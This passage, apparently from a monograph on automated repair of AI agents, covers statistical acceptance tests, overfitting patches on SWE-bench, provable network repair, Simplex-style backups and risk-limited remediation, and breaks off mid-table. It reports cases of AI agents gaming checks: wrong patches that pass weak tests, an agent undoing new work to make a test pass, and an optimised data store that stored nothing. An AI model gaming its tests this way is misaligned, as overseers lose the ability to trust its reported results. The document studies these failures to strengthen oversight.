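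The same monograph cites a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for coding agents to fix. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the most likely word every time, did not remove the variation, because small differences in the computing infrastructure still changed an early word and the runs then diverged.

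The shop chose its two samples by their results, so variation between runs biases both. Some of the correct conversations went well partly by luck. If the unrepaired assistant would get 1% of them wrong on a second attempt, 3,000 replays would show about 30 "regressions" even if the repair changed nothing. The known failures have the opposite bias, because some would succeed on a second attempt without any repair, as Dubey's plain reruns showed. The shop can correct for both biases by rerunning the unrepaired assistant on both samples and using the new results as the baseline.

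Repeating each conversation several times reduces the effect of luck within that conversation, but the shop needs to test more conversations to learn how the repair handles those outside the sample.

### Showing that a repair is not much worse

If the unrepaired assistant also makes errors on the sample, the rule of three no longer applies, and the shop has to compare two error rates. An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for this because it checks for clear evidence of a difference. Small samples seldom provide that evidence, so testers who used the smallest samples would approve the most repairs.

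A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a repair does no more than an acceptable amount of harm. Before the test, the shop sets a margin ε, the largest drop in the success rate it will accept. It then estimates the repair's effect on that rate and calculates a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of how bad the effect might be. The repair passes only if that bound is above −ε. Chen and colleagues' check for side effects instead rejected a method only when the evidence showed that it was worse.

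Suppose the shop accepts a loss of up to 0.5 percentage points and reruns 1,000 conversations that originally went well, using both versions of the assistant. The unrepaired version gets 10 wrong and the repaired one gets 12 wrong, with 8 conversations improving and 10 getting worse. The estimated loss is 0.2 points, but the 95% upper bound on the loss is 0.9, so the repair doesn't pass. If 10,000 conversations gave the same proportions, the upper bound would be 0.42 points and the repair would pass.

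The first of these results is inconclusive, because the test hasn't shown that the repair is harmful either. Lonkar's procedure keeps the old version in such cases but records them separately from rejections, because they need a larger test and not necessarily a different repair. The shop has to plan that larger test in advance, because if it keeps adding conversations until the repair passes, the repair has many chances to pass by luck.

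Small permitted losses can also add up. If each repair may be 0.5 points worse than the version before it, ten repairs could lower the score by five points without any of them failing its test. Lonkar proposes comparing every new version with the same fixed reference. If the reference has to change, the new reference must pass a test against the old one, with its own margin. The total loss since the first reference then cannot exceed the current margin plus the margins for each change of reference.

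### Choosing among many candidates

A supervisor can write repairs much faster than it can test them thoroughly. Suppose it writes 20 harmless but useless repairs, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 150 candidate repairs, roughly the number of methods behind Chen and colleagues' best result for deception, it would be more than 99.9%. Likewise, if a test misses 5% of harmful repairs and a supervisor tries 20 of them, at least one will probably pass.

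The usual defence is a held-out test, a set of cases that the search never uses. The supervisor compares its 20 candidates on one set of conversations, picks the best and tests it once on the held-out set. A useless candidate picked this way has only a 5% chance of passing that test, however many others it was compared with.

That protection lasts for one use. If the winner fails and the supervisor writes a new sentence in response, the held-out conversations have influenced the repair. After enough rounds of testing on the same conversations, the supervisor will have a sentence that suits them in particular, even if it only sees "pass" or "fail". Lonkar therefore requires a fresh sample for every changed candidate and a log of who or what has seen each result.

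The refund shop has plenty of new conversations, but someone has to work out whether each refund was right. At two minutes each, 3,000 decisions take 100 hours. A supervisor that writes a new repair every day would use up the held-out cases much faster than people could replace them.

Fresh samples also don't stop luck from accumulating over a series of tests. Twenty useless candidates with a new 5% test each still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false pass. If the shop knows that there will be 20, it can apply the Bonferroni correction and lower each candidate's chance of a false pass to 0.25%. A supervisor in continuous service has no final number, so Lonkar divides a total error budget α over an endless series:

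budget for candidate j = 6α / (π² j²)

With α at 5%, the first candidate gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The sum never exceeds 5%, but each candidate needs more evidence to pass than the one before. The supervisor can't restart the count after a rejection or a rollback, because that would restore budget it has already used.

### When the evaluator favours the repair

All these calculations assume that the test marks each conversation correctly. If a language model does the marking, it may give scores that are too high, and inflate them more for some repairs than for others. Advani found that judge models tend to favor confident endings, so a repair that made the refund assistant sound more confident could raise its score without improving its decisions.

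Lonkar's acceptance rule, which he calls Evidence-Governed Evolution, deals with this as well as with luck. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate so that nothing can change it during the test.
2. Run it on fresh inputs alongside the versions it has to be compared with.
3. On a second fresh sample, compare the everyday evaluator with a more trustworthy reference, such as a panel of people, to find out how much it overrates this candidate.
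4. Accept the candidate only if it improves at least one main objective by a set amount δ, loses no more than ε on any protected ability, and passes every fixed check, such as limits on which tools it may use.
5. Start with a canary release.

The fourth step uses a cautious estimate L of the true gain on each measure:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here, d is the average gain over n test cases, according to the evaluator, and w is the average amount by which the evaluator overrated the candidate over m calibration cases. The two square roots allow for chance variation in the two samples, with e and c as the permitted probabilities of error. The candidate needs an L of at least δ on one main objective and at least −ε on every protected ability.

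Lonkar tested the rule by simulation, with random numbers in place of an agent. Each campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Good ones raised the true score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. To be accepted, a candidate had to show a gain of at least 0.05. A "naive" rule, used for comparison, made the same allowance for luck in the test sample but treated the evaluator's scores as correct. The table shows the number of campaigns in which each rule accepted at least one harmful candidate.

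| Evaluator's bias towards the candidate | Naive rule | Rule with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

With these settings, about three campaigns in 3,000 would by chance contain no harmful candidate, so the naive rule failed in practically every campaign in which it could fail. It failed in 2,997 campaigns both with 5,000 test cases per candidate and with 80,000, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the evaluator's bias.

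The sharp jump between biases of 0.10 and 0.25 follows from the numbers Lonkar chose. A harmful candidate with a true effect of −0.10 appears to have no effect when the bias is 0.10, so it fails. With a bias of 0.25, it appears to gain 0.15, three times the 0.05 it needs to pass. The change from failing to passing comes at a bias of 0.15, and would come at a lower bias if the harm were milder.

The simulation also makes several assumptions that a live system may not meet. It assumes that cases are independent, that the evaluator is equally generous to every candidate, and that no candidate affects the protected ability. It also treats the reference as correct by definition and draws the calibration cases from the same population as the test cases. Lonkar deliberately broke the last assumption by using calibration cases that showed a bias of 0.05 when the real bias was 0.25. The calibrated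 rule then accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Lonkar says it offers no evidence about a real agent.

The number of cases required is another obstacle. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates. Lonkar calculates that being sure of detecting a candidate that beats its threshold by 0.10 takes about 85,000 cases per measure for the first candidate, four-fifths of them for calibration, and about 232,000 for the hundredth. The refund assistant's whole error rate is only 0.02, so the test would have to detect a much smaller margin. Detecting a margin of 0.01 would take 100 times as many cases, or about 8.5 million for the first candidate, which is more than two years of conversations.

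Much of the required number of cases comes from a formula that allows for the most variable scores possible. Where most conversations go well under both versions, the results vary far less, and methods that take this into account need fewer cases. The paired example above reached a useful answer with 10,000. The third step of Lonkar's procedure, checking the evaluator separately on the old and new versions, is probably the most worth copying, since even a small check could reveal a large bias.

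### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

For more than a decade, software engineers have been measuring how often bad repairs pass tests. In automated program repair, software generates changes to a faulty program, called patches, and keeps one that passes the program's tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues examined whether such patches worked. They let the repair tools use one set of tests, Wu and colleagues recount, and judged the patches with another, independently written set. Some patches overfitted, meaning they passed the first set but failed the second. When the first set was more thorough, the patches did better on the second. Patches written by novice programmers also overfitted.

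In another 2015 study, Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier tools had reported as successes. Some did not pass the intended tests and had been reported as successes only because the software that ran the tests was faulty. In one setup, the program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. Long and Rinard later found that, in the search spaces they studied, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving the tools more patches to choose from could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the tools were more likely to find a wrong patch first.

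Coding agents based on language models have the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Django, a popular framework for building websites. The code had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The benchmark's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches passed even though they didn't convert other values to text. A password stored as a number would have caused an error. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django patch that corrects one function but omits a necessary change to the code for processing web addresses. It passes because no test runs that code.

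Several teams have estimated how common such patches are on SWE-bench and its Verified version. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier, lower estimates. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues used language models to search for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' patch.

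| Source | Patches | How the team checked them | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* | Passing patches from three systems | Study of patch correctness | 7.8% on average |
| Study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* | 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent | By hand | 12.75% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents | Stronger tests | 19.8% |
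| Ma, Mikek and colleagues | 425 passing patches by Claude Opus 4.8 | Search for differences from the developers' patch | About 32% |

(Ma, Mikek and colleagues give their result as 26.8% of the passing patches. But the pass rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2% of 500 tasks, so 26.8 is the drop in percentage points, and the share of passing patches is 134 out of 425.)

Each team used a different method and different patches, so the rising figures don't show that agents are getting worse. The two highest figures may also be too high, because a patch can differ from the developers' version and still be a valid solution. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too specific on 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected those tests. Leaving out those tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total. The figures range from about one in 12 to one in three passing patches, and even the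 lowest is far above the 1% at which the refund repair becomes pointless.

The two percentages measure different things, since a wrong patch may break only a few cases. Still, a refund assistant's tests are unlikely to be better than those of a mature software project, where the expected results are precise and programmers have added tests for years. The supervisor also searches for repairs that pass, as the patching tools do, so it too tends to find wrong repairs that its tests miss.

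Choosing the agent with the highest score doesn't solve this, because weak tests can also rank agents in the wrong order. On Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, the agent that had ranked first fell to fifth, and its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

An optimising agent can also find a shortcut that no tester imagined. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a data store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store anything. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could generate them again, and nobody had specified that it must store them. Likewise, a supervisor could eliminate wrong refunds by making the assistant pass every customer to a person, unless the tests count that as a failure.

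Looking for bad repairs that pass the tests, then adding tests to catch them, helps more than adding more tests of the same kind. Yu and colleagues' first batch of extra tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that no test had yet run raised this only to 198. They then had a language model write wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251. The refund shop can do the same by writing deliberately bad sentences, such as an instruction to go by the first delivery date on every order. If that sentence passes, the test set needs more orders with two parcels.

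### What happened when engineers reviewed the fixes

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports results from everyday use at Meta. The agent starts from a failing test and writes a patch. Before an engineer sees the patch, it has to pass the original test, a language-model judge and Meta's automatic checks on the affected code. Between February and April 2025, 1,589 patches passed these checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and put 405 of those (31.5%) into the code.

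The other reviewed patches weren't all wrong. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only now and then. Other comments described harmful patches. The agent sometimes made a test pass by undoing the new work that had broken it, when it should have updated the test. One patch would have removed a setting that a live program was using. Meta responded by adding a check that flags patches that largely reverse a recent change.

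The judge's results are more informative because engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches for comparison. They considered 187 unacceptable, sometimes because of style or maintenance rather than because the code failed.

| Engineers' verdict | Judge rejected | Judge approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (187) | 72 | 115 |
| Acceptable (57) | 11 | 46 |

The judge was right 87% of the time when it rejected a patch, but engineers agreed with only 29% of its approvals. A judge like this is useful for discarding bad repairs before anyone spends time on them, but its approval is weak evidence that a repair is good. Meta used it as a filter and left the final decision to engineers.

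The judge ran on an older Llama-based model, and current systems may do better. In *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), a Google study, three experienced developers assessed an agent's suggested fixes for 195 randomly chosen test failures and rated 131 (67%) correct. The two companies' figures come from different tasks and standards, so comparing them doesn't show whether systems have improved. But at either company, releasing every suggestion without review would have put many bad changes into service.

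## Can a repair be guaranteed safe in advance?

Even thousands of clean replays leave some doubt about a repair. A guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, given certain assumptions. For the refund assistant, the property could be that no refund exceeds the value of the order, and the set would be every possible conversation. The assumptions would include that the order record is correct and that the assistant can send money only through the payment tool.

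Engineers can try to prove that the repaired model has a particular property, add a simple, verified backup, or restrict what the model and its supervisor can do. A correct proof can still be of little use if the property is trivial, the proof covers very few inputs, or one of its assumptions fails once the model is live.

### Provable repair of neural networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to a network's weights that makes its output correct on a list of inputs:

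minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to Aₓ N(x; θ + Δ) ≤ bₓ for every x in X

Here, θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the change, and N(x; θ + Δ) for the repaired network's output on input x. X is the list of inputs, and Aₓ and bₓ set limits on the output for each one. For an image classifier, the limits might require "squirrel" to score higher than any other label. A small change should do less damage to the network's other behaviour, but the proof covers only the inputs in X.

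Their worked example is a network with one input and one output. It returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair has to bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are:

output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

To fix the first output, a must be at least 0.6. That lowers the second output from −1 to −1.9, so b and c have to raise it by 1.7. A unit of b raises it more than a unit of c does, so the solver returns the smallest total change, a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2, exactly on their limits, so both inputs are fixed.

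Ordinary networks don't give such simple equations. Changing an early weight affects both what the hidden units compute and which of them switch on, so the output can change abruptly. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by making two copies of the network. One stays frozen and determines which units are on, while the other computes the output. Changing any single layer of the second copy then has an exactly linear effect on the output, so a standard solver can find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the limits, or prove that none exists.

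The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if the network's output consists of straight pieces. Suppose the original example network's output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Two straight pieces cover that range and meet at 1, so only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 need checking. Setting a to −0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at those points, which proves that the output stays within the limits for the whole range.

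The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a small aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair only two-dimensional slices of the input space. They also had to rewrite the safety property. It allowed either of two instructions to the pilot, which a linear program can't express, so they required whichever one the network was already closer to giving. The repair was provably correct on all ten slices and broke none of 5,466 correct cases elsewhere, but it left 290 of a separate set of 5,466 known violations in place.

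The largest test used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that classified only 18.6% of 752 misleading photographs correctly. The repair corrected all 752 in under nine minutes, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, even with the best choice of layer. Conventional fine-tuning lowered it by 13 to 15 points. A 5.3-point drop would add about 530 errors a day to the 200 the refund assistant already makes.

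### Larger networks and narrower guarantees

An obvious response is to list the successes that the repair must preserve as well as the failures it must fix. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for BERT and DistilBERT, two language models used to classify whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The failures were sentences altered to fool the model.

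| Task and model | Listed failures fixed | Listed successes preserved | Other successes broken | Accuracy on new altered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 108 of 108 | 800 of 800 | 8.6% | 22.3% → 69.0% |
| Reviews, BERT | 105 of 105 | 800 of 800 | 7.3% | 23.2% → 64.7% |
| Sentence pairs, DistilBERT | 47 of 47 | 200 of 200 | 16.2% | 37.4% → 44.1% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 50 of 50 | 200 of 200 | 13.8% | 39.3% → 47.9% |

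Every listed case came out right, but the repairs broke between 7% and 16% of the other cases that the model had handled correctly just before. For the refund assistant, a repair that breaks more than about 2% of such cases does more harm than good. The list of successes is still important, because without it accuracy on other cases fell almost to zero.

WARP's proof also relies on an approximation. In 16 of the 1,600 preserved review cases, the model still gave the right answer, but by a slightly smaller margin than the proof required. Hsu and colleagues therefore check the actual network at the end.

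*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method with a guarantee that covers whole groups of inputs. The networks make yes-or-no decisions about people, and the repair ensures that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, get the same decision. The method calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take across everyone similar to a listed person, then changes the weights so that the whole range of outputs falls on one side of the decision threshold. The calculation treats units as independent, which makes the ranges wider than necessary, so the method may change the weights more than the guarantee requires. The approach works because "similar" can be defined exactly for a table of attributes, but nobody has such a definition for free text, such as messages from two customers who describe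 the same late parcel in different words.

The largest networks in recent work are open language models. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits Llama 3 and Qwen 3, changing only the last few layers to keep the calculation manageable. The guarantee covers how strongly the model's output depends on each part of a listed input, but not whether the output is right.

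*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repairing what a language model writes. The team tested it on five open models that sometimes produced toxic text about particular groups of people:

1. A separate scoring program reads the model's text as it grows and finds the point at which it becomes toxic.
2. FORGE removes nearby words one at a time to see which contributes most to the score.
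3. It tries the model's other likely choices at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable.
4. It changes the model's final layer so that an acceptable word outranks the toxic ones.
5. The model writes the whole text again, and FORGE keeps the change only if the toxicity score hasn't risen.

Nothing nonlinear follows the final layer, so the fourth step needs no approximation. (FORGE can also use another editing method that doesn't come with this proof.) But the guarantee covers only the ranking of a few words after one exact text. For the refund assistant, it could prove that "approved" ranks above "refused" at one point in one recorded conversation, but the proof wouldn't cover a customer who phrased the complaint differently.

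Even a correct proof that a repair is safe may not apply to the model customers use. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and repair tools usually find precise weights and then round them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that finding a repair among rounded weights is a different mathematical problem. A supervisor would have to repeat the verification on the rounded model.

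### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers can guarantee that a system is safe without proving anything about its complex part. The Simplex architecture combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple backup controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

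The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still help. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there indefinitely. A common rule is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and switch as soon as the system leaves this smaller region.

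Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At full speed it needs 2 metres to stop, so it is recoverable as long as the nearest obstacle is at least that far away. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks. The module therefore has to apply the brakes once an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres away.

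This is attractive for automated repair because the proof doesn't depend on the advanced controller. If a supervisor kept installing bad repairs to that controller, the robot would stop too often or take poor routes, but it would not hit the obstacle. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the guarantee requires the backup and the decision module to run correctly. The supervisor must therefore not be allowed to repair either of them.

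The definition of "safe" can also change after deployment, such as when an area is closed. The new unsafe region makes the existing safety proof out of date. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes repairing the proof only around that region and reusing the structure of earlier proofs.

### A backup for a language-model agent

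*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the transfer of such ideas to language-model agents an open question. One difficulty is that the robot approaches an obstacle gradually, while the refund assistant can go from a harmless conversation to a wrong payment in a single step. With no distance or maximum speed from which to calculate a safety margin, the decision module would have to examine each proposed action before it takes effect.

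The backup could be very simple. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that looks after the power systems of a vehicle fleet. If one of its proposals fails a check, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and calls a person. For the refund assistant, a few lines of ordinary code could hold the payment, tell the customer that an employee will decide, and add the case to a queue. An engineer can verify this code because it doesn't involve a language model.

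Stopping works as a backup for refunds because a refund can be delayed. A hospital robot that stops in a corridor may leave a patient stranded, so its backup would need to do more than stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible answer. It replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system is running, and shows that this can prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even if both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands. A language model could then propose the backup plan too, as long as separate software could verify the plan before the agent relied on it.

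There is little evidence from language-model agents. *VReAct* (2026) adds fixed checks to an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model. Every run with the checks ended with a decision and a recorded reason. The agent never ended a run with a refusal when the checks were absent. But none of the agents gave a confidently wrong answer, so the pilot study couldn't test whether the checks catch mistakes like the refund assistant's.

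A backup can also hide a bad repair. If the new sentence makes the assistant propose so many forbidden payments that half of all customers go to the queue, the guarantee still holds, but the assistant is much less useful to the shop. The supervisor should count how often the backup takes over and treat a sharp rise as a regression.

### Rules outside the model

The decision module's rules are easier to write if the agent can act only through typed actions, which are commands with a fixed name and fixed kinds of input. For example, a refund action might take an order number and an amount in pounds. Its preconditions, the facts that must be true before it runs, might be that the order exists and that the assistant has looked up the delivery date. Nowaczyk recommends checking preconditions in a separate gateway between the model and its tools, and giving each tool only the permissions it needs.

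The same approach can restrict the supervisor to typed repairs. One such repair might replace a marked section of the assistant's instructions, but only if a copy of the old text exists. The supervisor would have no command for changing the payment limit or switching off the gateway. GuardedAct's five types of repair are a restriction of this kind. STRATUS, another system for repairing cloud services, restricts its actions so that it can undo a failed repair.

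*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund assistant, a rule could be:

- Trigger: the assistant calls the payment tool.
- Condition: this refund plus any earlier refunds on the order would exceed the order's value.
- Response: block the payment and send the case to a person.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the response chosen. Besides blocking an action, AgentSpec can prompt the user to confirm it or have the agent re-examine what it did. If the agent makes the final decision, the outcome again depends on the language model, so only blocking the payment can guarantee that the limit holds.

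In tests using rules written by people, AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of cases with code-running agents, eliminated hazardous actions by robot-like agents, and kept self-driving vehicles within the traffic laws tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot-like agents, those rules caught about 71% of the hazards. A supervisor that writes its own rules may therefore leave gaps, even if the software enforces those rules strictly.

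Rules can also fail if several agents act at once. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. Each may be free to spend the money, but if both spend it together, they exceed the limit. The refund shop has the same problem if a customer opens two conversations about one £60 order. Both checks find that the shop has refunded nothing so far, and both approve £60. The paper proposes that one component with a view of the whole system judge every proposal. The shop's gateway would have to record each approved refund before checking the next one.

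### Properties that are hard to state

The main objection to such guarantees is that the most important properties of an AI system are hard to state formally. The shop wants its assistant to be fair, honest and helpful, and nobody can write those as limits on a number. FORGE needed another program to determine what counts as toxic, so its results are only as good as that program's classifications. Even a rule that sounds more precise, such as "Pay the refund that the customer is owed", depends on what happened to the parcel, which the order record may not show.

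The objection is right about the assistant's behaviour as a whole, but narrow properties can still be worth enforcing. If the payment gateway blocks every refund above the order value, the limit holds whatever the supervisor changes in the assistant's instructions or model, as long as the order values are correct and every payment goes through the gateway. The gateway would stop a £10,000 refund on a £40 order, even if the error were so rare that a test could easily miss it.

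The limit would do little about the 200 wrong refunds a day, because a £40 refund on a £40 order can still be a mistake. It would also let the assistant refuse every valid claim. The shop could prevent some of those refusals with another narrow rule that only a person can refuse a refund on an order sent in several parcels. To enforce it, the shop would have to make refusal a typed action that passes through the gateway. Even then, the assistant could tell a customer in conversation that there was no point in applying, and the gateway would have no action to block.

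## When may the supervisor act without asking?

A payment limit can cap the damage from a bad repair, but the shop still has to decide whether to install the repair. The supervisor can apply it, gather more evidence, ask a person, or do nothing. The right choice depends on how likely the repair is to work and how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause.

### The expected-cost rule

The usual rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost:

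expected cost of an option = Σ (probability of an outcome × cost of that outcome)

The following invented figures show how this works for the refund assistant over the next 30 days:

- Each wrong outcome costs the shop £10, so the present 200 failures cost £2,000 a day.
- There is a 50% chance that the new sentence is good. A good sentence fixes half of the failures, breaks nothing and saves £1,000 a day.
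- A bad sentence fixes nothing and spoils another 300 conversations, which costs an extra £3,000 a day. The shop needs five days to notice and remove it.
- A test on the copy takes a day, costs £2,000 (100 hours of checking at £20 an hour) and stops 90% of bad repairs.
- A reviewer also takes a day, costs £100 and stops 50% of bad repairs.
- The test and the reviewer both let every good repair through.

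| Option | Cost if the repair is good | Cost if it is bad | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply it now | £30,000 | £75,000 | £52,500 |
| Test it first | £33,000 | £63,500 | £48,250 |
| Ask a person | £31,100 | £67,600 | £49,350 |
| Do nothing | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |

Testing is the cheapest option here, but the best choice depends on how likely the repair is to be good. Below about 11%, the shop should leave the assistant alone. Between 11% and 68% it should test the repair, between 68% and 87% it should ask the reviewer, and above 87% it should apply the repair at once.

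Waiting a day also costs £1,000 if the repair is good. If the failures cost so much that a good repair saved more than £9,500 a day, applying it immediately would be cheapest even at a 50% chance of success.

The probability that a repair is correct is hard to estimate. A supervisor can estimate it from its own past repairs if it has made enough of them and someone has recorded the results. Without such a record, 50% is not a pessimistic guess, because the best diagnosis methods still misidentify the faulty step about half the time. The rule also averages rare, very costly mistakes with ordinary ones, so the shop may want to limit harm as well as keep the average cost low.

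### Putting a limit on bad repairs

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, build such a limit into a supervisor for cloud services. They describe its task as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a decision-maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The aim is the highest total reward over time. The constrained version keeps a second total, for harm, and rules out any strategy whose expected harm exceeds a set limit:

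maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total harm ≤ ε

A repair that resolves the incident earns a reward of 1. A partial fix or a call to an engineer earns 0, and a failed repair earns a negative reward. The harm total counts "false remediations", which are repairs that fail or make matters worse. Dai and colleagues set the limit for this total at 0.10.

The supervisor can choose from 12 repairs, four to six of which apply to each type of fault. It can also call an engineer, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing, so it has the same four options as the refund shop.

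During training, the software applies a penalty for false repairs. The penalty rises while they exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it, which makes the strategy more cautious until the average is acceptable. An acceptable average could still include a few disastrous repairs, so when an incident occurs, the supervisor also checks each candidate repair's blast radius (how much of the system it could affect), the chance that it can't be undone, and how much five separate models' predictions of its outcome differ. It rejects a repair that exceeds the threshold on any of the three, however promising it looks otherwise.

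In one incident, a network fault cut off a payment service. The obvious repair was a restart, but that might have corrupted payments in progress. The supervisor rejected the restart because its irreversibility score was 0.59, above the threshold of 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, which scored 0.12, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Train Ticket, a benchmark application with 41 services. They injected 11 types of fault and collected 8,320 decisions from 1,664 incidents, trying each repair on an isolated copy. The training data, which they describe as historical incident logs, came from a simulated operator that picked actions at random a quarter of the time.

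| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook (a standard repair for each fault) | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Learned strategy with a single harm limit | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| Full method, but a fixed threshold for asking | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

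The paper's main claim is that the full method cuts false repairs by 39% compared with the runbook, but most of that cut may come from passing decisions to a person. The full method passes on more than a third of its decisions, while the runbook passes on none, and incidents that the person then resolves count as successes. The formula for the limit implies that the false-repair rate is a share of all decisions, including those passed on. If so, at least 17.6% of the repairs that the full method carried out by itself were false, compared with 18.3% for the runbook.

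In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adjusting the learned methods so that each sent about 34% of decisions to a person. The full method had a false repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% for the best competitor. The three separate risk checks and the flexible threshold therefore seem to help, though by much less than 39%.

The limit did not quite hold either. The measured rate was 11.2% with a limit of 10%, and 7.8% with a limit of 5%. Dai and colleagues say their argument offers no formal guarantee, because it assumes that the training data cover whatever happens in service. A company that can accept a rate of 10% should set the limit lower and measure the actual rate.

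The method also asks for help less often when the engineers are busy. It referred 27.8% of decisions to them at half load and only 2.8% at 80% load. A restart is no safer when engineers are busy, though their time is more valuable then. If nobody is free to answer, the supervisor could also wait or do nothing. The results don't include a false-repair rate for busy periods, when it would matter most.

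The list of options and the explicit limit should transfer well to an AI agent. The learned estimates may not, because they rely on thousands of recorded outcomes for 12 fixed repairs whose effects show within 60 seconds. A newly written sentence has no recorded outcomes, and the shop may not learn about a wrong refund for days.

### Stepping in before an irreversible action

Repairing a single run puts less at risk, so a supervisor may be able to do it without asking even if it isn't allowed to change the instructions. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this on AI agents doing a job much like the refund assistant's. They work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, compensating customers for late deliveries, handling product recalls and recording damaged stock.

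Before each irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or the declaration that the task is complete), the supervisor receives the run so far and the pending action. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, such as opening a policy document that the agent skipped. It may replace only one action per run, it can't advise the agent, and it isn't told whether the run would otherwise fail.

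Canale and Soulis measured the effect by restoring the simulation to the moment of the intervention and letting the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is the difference in success rates between the two sets, and the second set is the control, like Dubey's plain rerun.

The 87 runs consisted of 62 that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

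| Supervisor | Failing runs: interventions | Failing runs: change in success | Good runs: interventions | Good runs: change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
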